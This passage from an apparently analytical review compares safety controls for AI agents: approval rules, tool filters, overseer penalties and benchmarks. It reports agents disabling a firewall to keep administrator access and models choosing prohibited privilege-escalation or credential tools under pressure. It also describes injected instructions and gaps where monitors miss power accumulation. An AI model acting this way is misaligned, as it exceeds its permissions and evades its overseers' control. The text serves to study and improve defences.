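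Waghmare and Sufi partly address this with a session-wide rule. Once the agent has read any data, every later call that could send data out counts as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. This restricts what the agent can send out, but not what it can learn. The agent could still read a colleague's password and later use it inside the company without sending any data out.

They estimated the effect of the session rule on 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025. In 949 of the runs, the benchmark's designers had planted hostile instructions in the material the agent read. The attackers' goal was met in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of these to a particular action. The table shows how often three rules would have asked for approval:

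| Rule | Attack actions it would have stopped to ask about | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every write | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes with the session rule | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The last rule covers 11 more attack actions than asking before every write, with only nine more requests. All 11 depend on treating retrieving a web page as a possible leak. Without that assumption, the rule covers only 18. The figures also don't show that anyone would have refused the requests, since the runs had already taken place.

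The number of requests is a practical problem. The agent succeeded in 770 of the harmless runs, but it would have finished only 119 of those without asking for approval. People who approve requests all day may stop reading them, and would then probably approve a request for administrator rights as quickly as a request to move a meeting. A budget for R2 actions would reduce the interruptions but let more purchases through.

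### When giving it back does the damage

A resource can be easy to return today and hard to return next week, because other people may start using it. Waghmare and Sufi tested something similar with files and databases. They had an agent edit a file, let another person edit it afterward, and then restored the saved original, which erased the other person's work in all eight tests. In a small database, the agent created a table, somebody else added a row to it, and Waghmare and Sufi then removed the table. This returned the database to exactly how it looked before the agent touched it, but deleted the other person's row.

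The same could happen with servers. An agent starts twenty of them on a company's cluster, and a week later a research team is storing the only copy of its results there. Shutting the servers down would fully restore the earlier setup but destroy the results. A check that rated starting the servers as R1 would have allowed it, but should now rate shutting them down as R4. The agent has become harder to remove without taking any further action, because other people now depend on what it set up.

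More careful procedures can help. When the two edits were in separate paragraphs, a method that merges both versions removed the agent's change and kept the other person's. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a human to sort out. These tests covered small artificial files, with each person writing in turn. Waghmare and Sufi say they have not tested permission changes or the revocation of access, so there is no evidence yet on how reliably an agent could hand back the resources that matter most here.

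### Tools as power

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) aims to regulate power itself. It defines an agent's power in a state as the set of available actions, which in practice means the tools the agent can call. This is much easier to measure than the average reward over random goals that Turner and colleagues use. It also increases as soon as an agent gains access to more tools. An agent that logs in as an administrator, for example, has more power than before, whether or not it could have logged in later.

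Their system then removes tools from the list before the agent chooses. From all actions A, the ideal filter keeps

$$\Phi^*_t = \{\,a \in A \mid P(s' \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s_t, a) = 0\,\}$$

where sₜ is the current state and s′ the next one. The unsafe states are those in which a catastrophe has happened, together with those from which every available action leads to one. A language model trained to predict the results of tool calls estimates which tools to remove. If the agent still requests a call that the model expects to end in an unsafe state, the system blocks it.

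In the paper's main illustration, an agent logs into an administrator account to complete a network task. Without the filter, it disables the firewall to keep its access. The filter hides the tool for disabling the firewall, so the agent opens the particular ports it needs instead. It keeps the administrator account in both cases.

Under the formula, a state with administrator rights isn't unsafe as long as the agent has at least one harmless action available, and an agent with many tools nearly always does. Extra tools can move a state out of the unsafe set, because they add ways to avoid the catastrophe. The ideal filter therefore restricts the tools that lead directly to failure and leaves the agent free to gain power that it could misuse later. Wang and colleagues call such high-power states critical and watch them more closely, but don't forbid them.

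One advantage of the filter over an irreversibility veto is that its designers choose what counts as failure. In the six-state world, they could list locking out other users as a failure even though the agent could let them back in. The agent would then lose the tool for locking people out, but it could still take the credentials, and it could still pause the backups unless the designers had listed that too. A trained filter may remove more tools than the formula requires, since it learns from examples and not from the definition.

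To test the system, Wang and colleagues built PowerSeeking Bench, a set of 112 prompts with 80 simulated tools. Some of the tools gain resources, for example by renting a cluster of graphics processors, creating a digital wallet or reading an access key. The system prompts put efficiency above safety, and obstacles such as a refused permission tempt the agent to look for more access. In the table, safety is the share of cases without the risky behavior, and utility is the share in which the agent did what the designers expected of it:

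| Agent | No defense: safety / utility | SafeMCP: safety / utility | Qwen3Guard-8B: safety / utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.37 / 0.17 | 0.92 / 0.35 | 1.00 / 0.05 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.57 / 0.12 | 0.97 / 0.29 | 1.00 / 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 / 0.13 | 0.88 / 0.19 | 1.00 / 0.00 |

Qwen3Guard, a general safety filter that stops the agent when it finds a step unsafe, prevents all the risky behavior, but agents using it complete almost no tasks. SafeMCP is somewhat less safe but lets agents complete many more. Its utility was the highest of the defenses compared with GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash, and it tied with AgentMonitor at 0.19 with Llama 3.1 8B. Even in its best result, agents completed only about a third of the tasks.

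These improvements are large, but they are weaker evidence about power than the benchmark's name suggests. Each test links a step that gains power to a harmful final step, and under the scoring rules the risk arises when an irreversible hazard occurs, so an agent that rented the processors and then stopped would probably not count as a failure. The three agents are also old and fairly weak. Wang and colleagues left GPT-4o out of this test because it often declined to seek power in the first place.

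### Scores from overseers

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the scores that go into the penalty come from a panel of overseers. The penalty for action a in state s is

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\,q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\,\right|$$

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious default action. A gain in power counts only if it changes somebody's score. If every overseer rates taking administrator credentials the same as leaving them alone, the penalty is zero.

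Suppose the agent values the credentials 5 points above the default. If the overseers' scores change by 10 points in total, a penalty weight of 0.5 is enough to stop it. If they change by 1 point, the weight has to be 5, and if they don't change at all, no weight is high enough. An overseer could easily give a low score to a request for broad access, but only if somebody has told it to look for such requests.

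The test on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with moral choices, used five small language models as overseers to judge harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. None was specifically assigned to track how much money, access or influence the player gained, though the autonomy overseer might flag a player taking control away from other characters. In one game, an agent without oversight committed avoidable ethical violations at a rate of 21.5 per cent and earned a reward of 54.0. With a target rate of 15 per cent, violations fell to 12.7 per cent and the reward was essentially unchanged at 55.5. With a target of 5 per cent, violations fell to 6.2 per cent and the reward fell to 39.5.

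The system raises the penalty weight after a violation and lowers it after a step without one. With a target of 10 per cent, the weight peaked at 0.57 on average, and each step without a violation lowered it by 0.01. If an agent spent 57 steps collecting keys and money without committing a defined violation, a weight of 0.57 would fall to zero, so the penalty would be weakest when the agent had the most to misuse.

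### Forbidden steps under pressure

All of this matters more if agents take such steps without permission. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave language models a choice between a safe simulated tool and a harmful one that would complete the same task. The instructions prohibited the harmful tool and explained the consequences of using it. The safe tool returned an error every time, while up to twelve messages put the model under growing pressure to finish.

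In 110 of the benchmark's 979 scenarios, the harmful tool belongs to a category close to a resource-gaining step: 35 involve acquiring and managing resources, 30 raising the agent's own privileges and 45 getting hold of credentials. The harmful tools in the other scenarios range from evading detection to designing chemical weapons. The study uses "power-seeking" as the name of one of its six kinds of pressure, which also include shortage of time, money worries and threats to the model's survival.

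Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score for choosing the harmful tool under pressure, at 79 per cent. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest of the models that Sehwag and colleagues single out. These scores combine all the scenarios, so they don't show how often a model would take credentials. The test was also severe because only the harmful tool worked, though a model could still have stopped and left the task unfinished, as its instructions required. The results are good evidence that models of that generation would take a step they knew to be forbidden when nothing else worked, but weaker evidence that they would seek resources unprompted.

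The names of the tools made a large difference. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8 per cent when the harmful tools had alarming names and 59.3 per cent when they had harmless-sounding names. In one scenario, a tool for forcing a privilege escalation was renamed as a tool for enabling "direct log access mode", but its function and the warning about its consequences stayed the same.

Kovalenko and Redchych found a related weakness in their small models. Training taught the models to ask before destructive calls, but those that had never seen the effect labels relied on the names of particular tools and asked much less often when the tools were unfamiliar. Adding the labels to the tools' descriptions helped only a little. This is a good reason to keep the check outside the model, in a record that assigns a tool the same class whatever its name. The record still has to list gaining access as a reason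 to ask.
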